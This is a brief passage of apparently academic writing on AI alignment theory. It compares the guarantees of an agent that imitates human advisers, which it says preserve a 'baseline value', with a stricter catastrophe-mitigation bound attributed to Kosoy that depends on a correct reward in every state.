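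Advisers can also fail by doing nothing about an existing danger. If the adviser acts as people would have acted without the agent, matching the adviser preserves what Marklund and colleagues call baseline value. That value reflects any disaster those people would have failed to prevent. Kosoy's bound for catastrophe mitigation is stricter because it compares the agent with the optimum, but it also requires a reward that is correct in every state the agent should try to reach.
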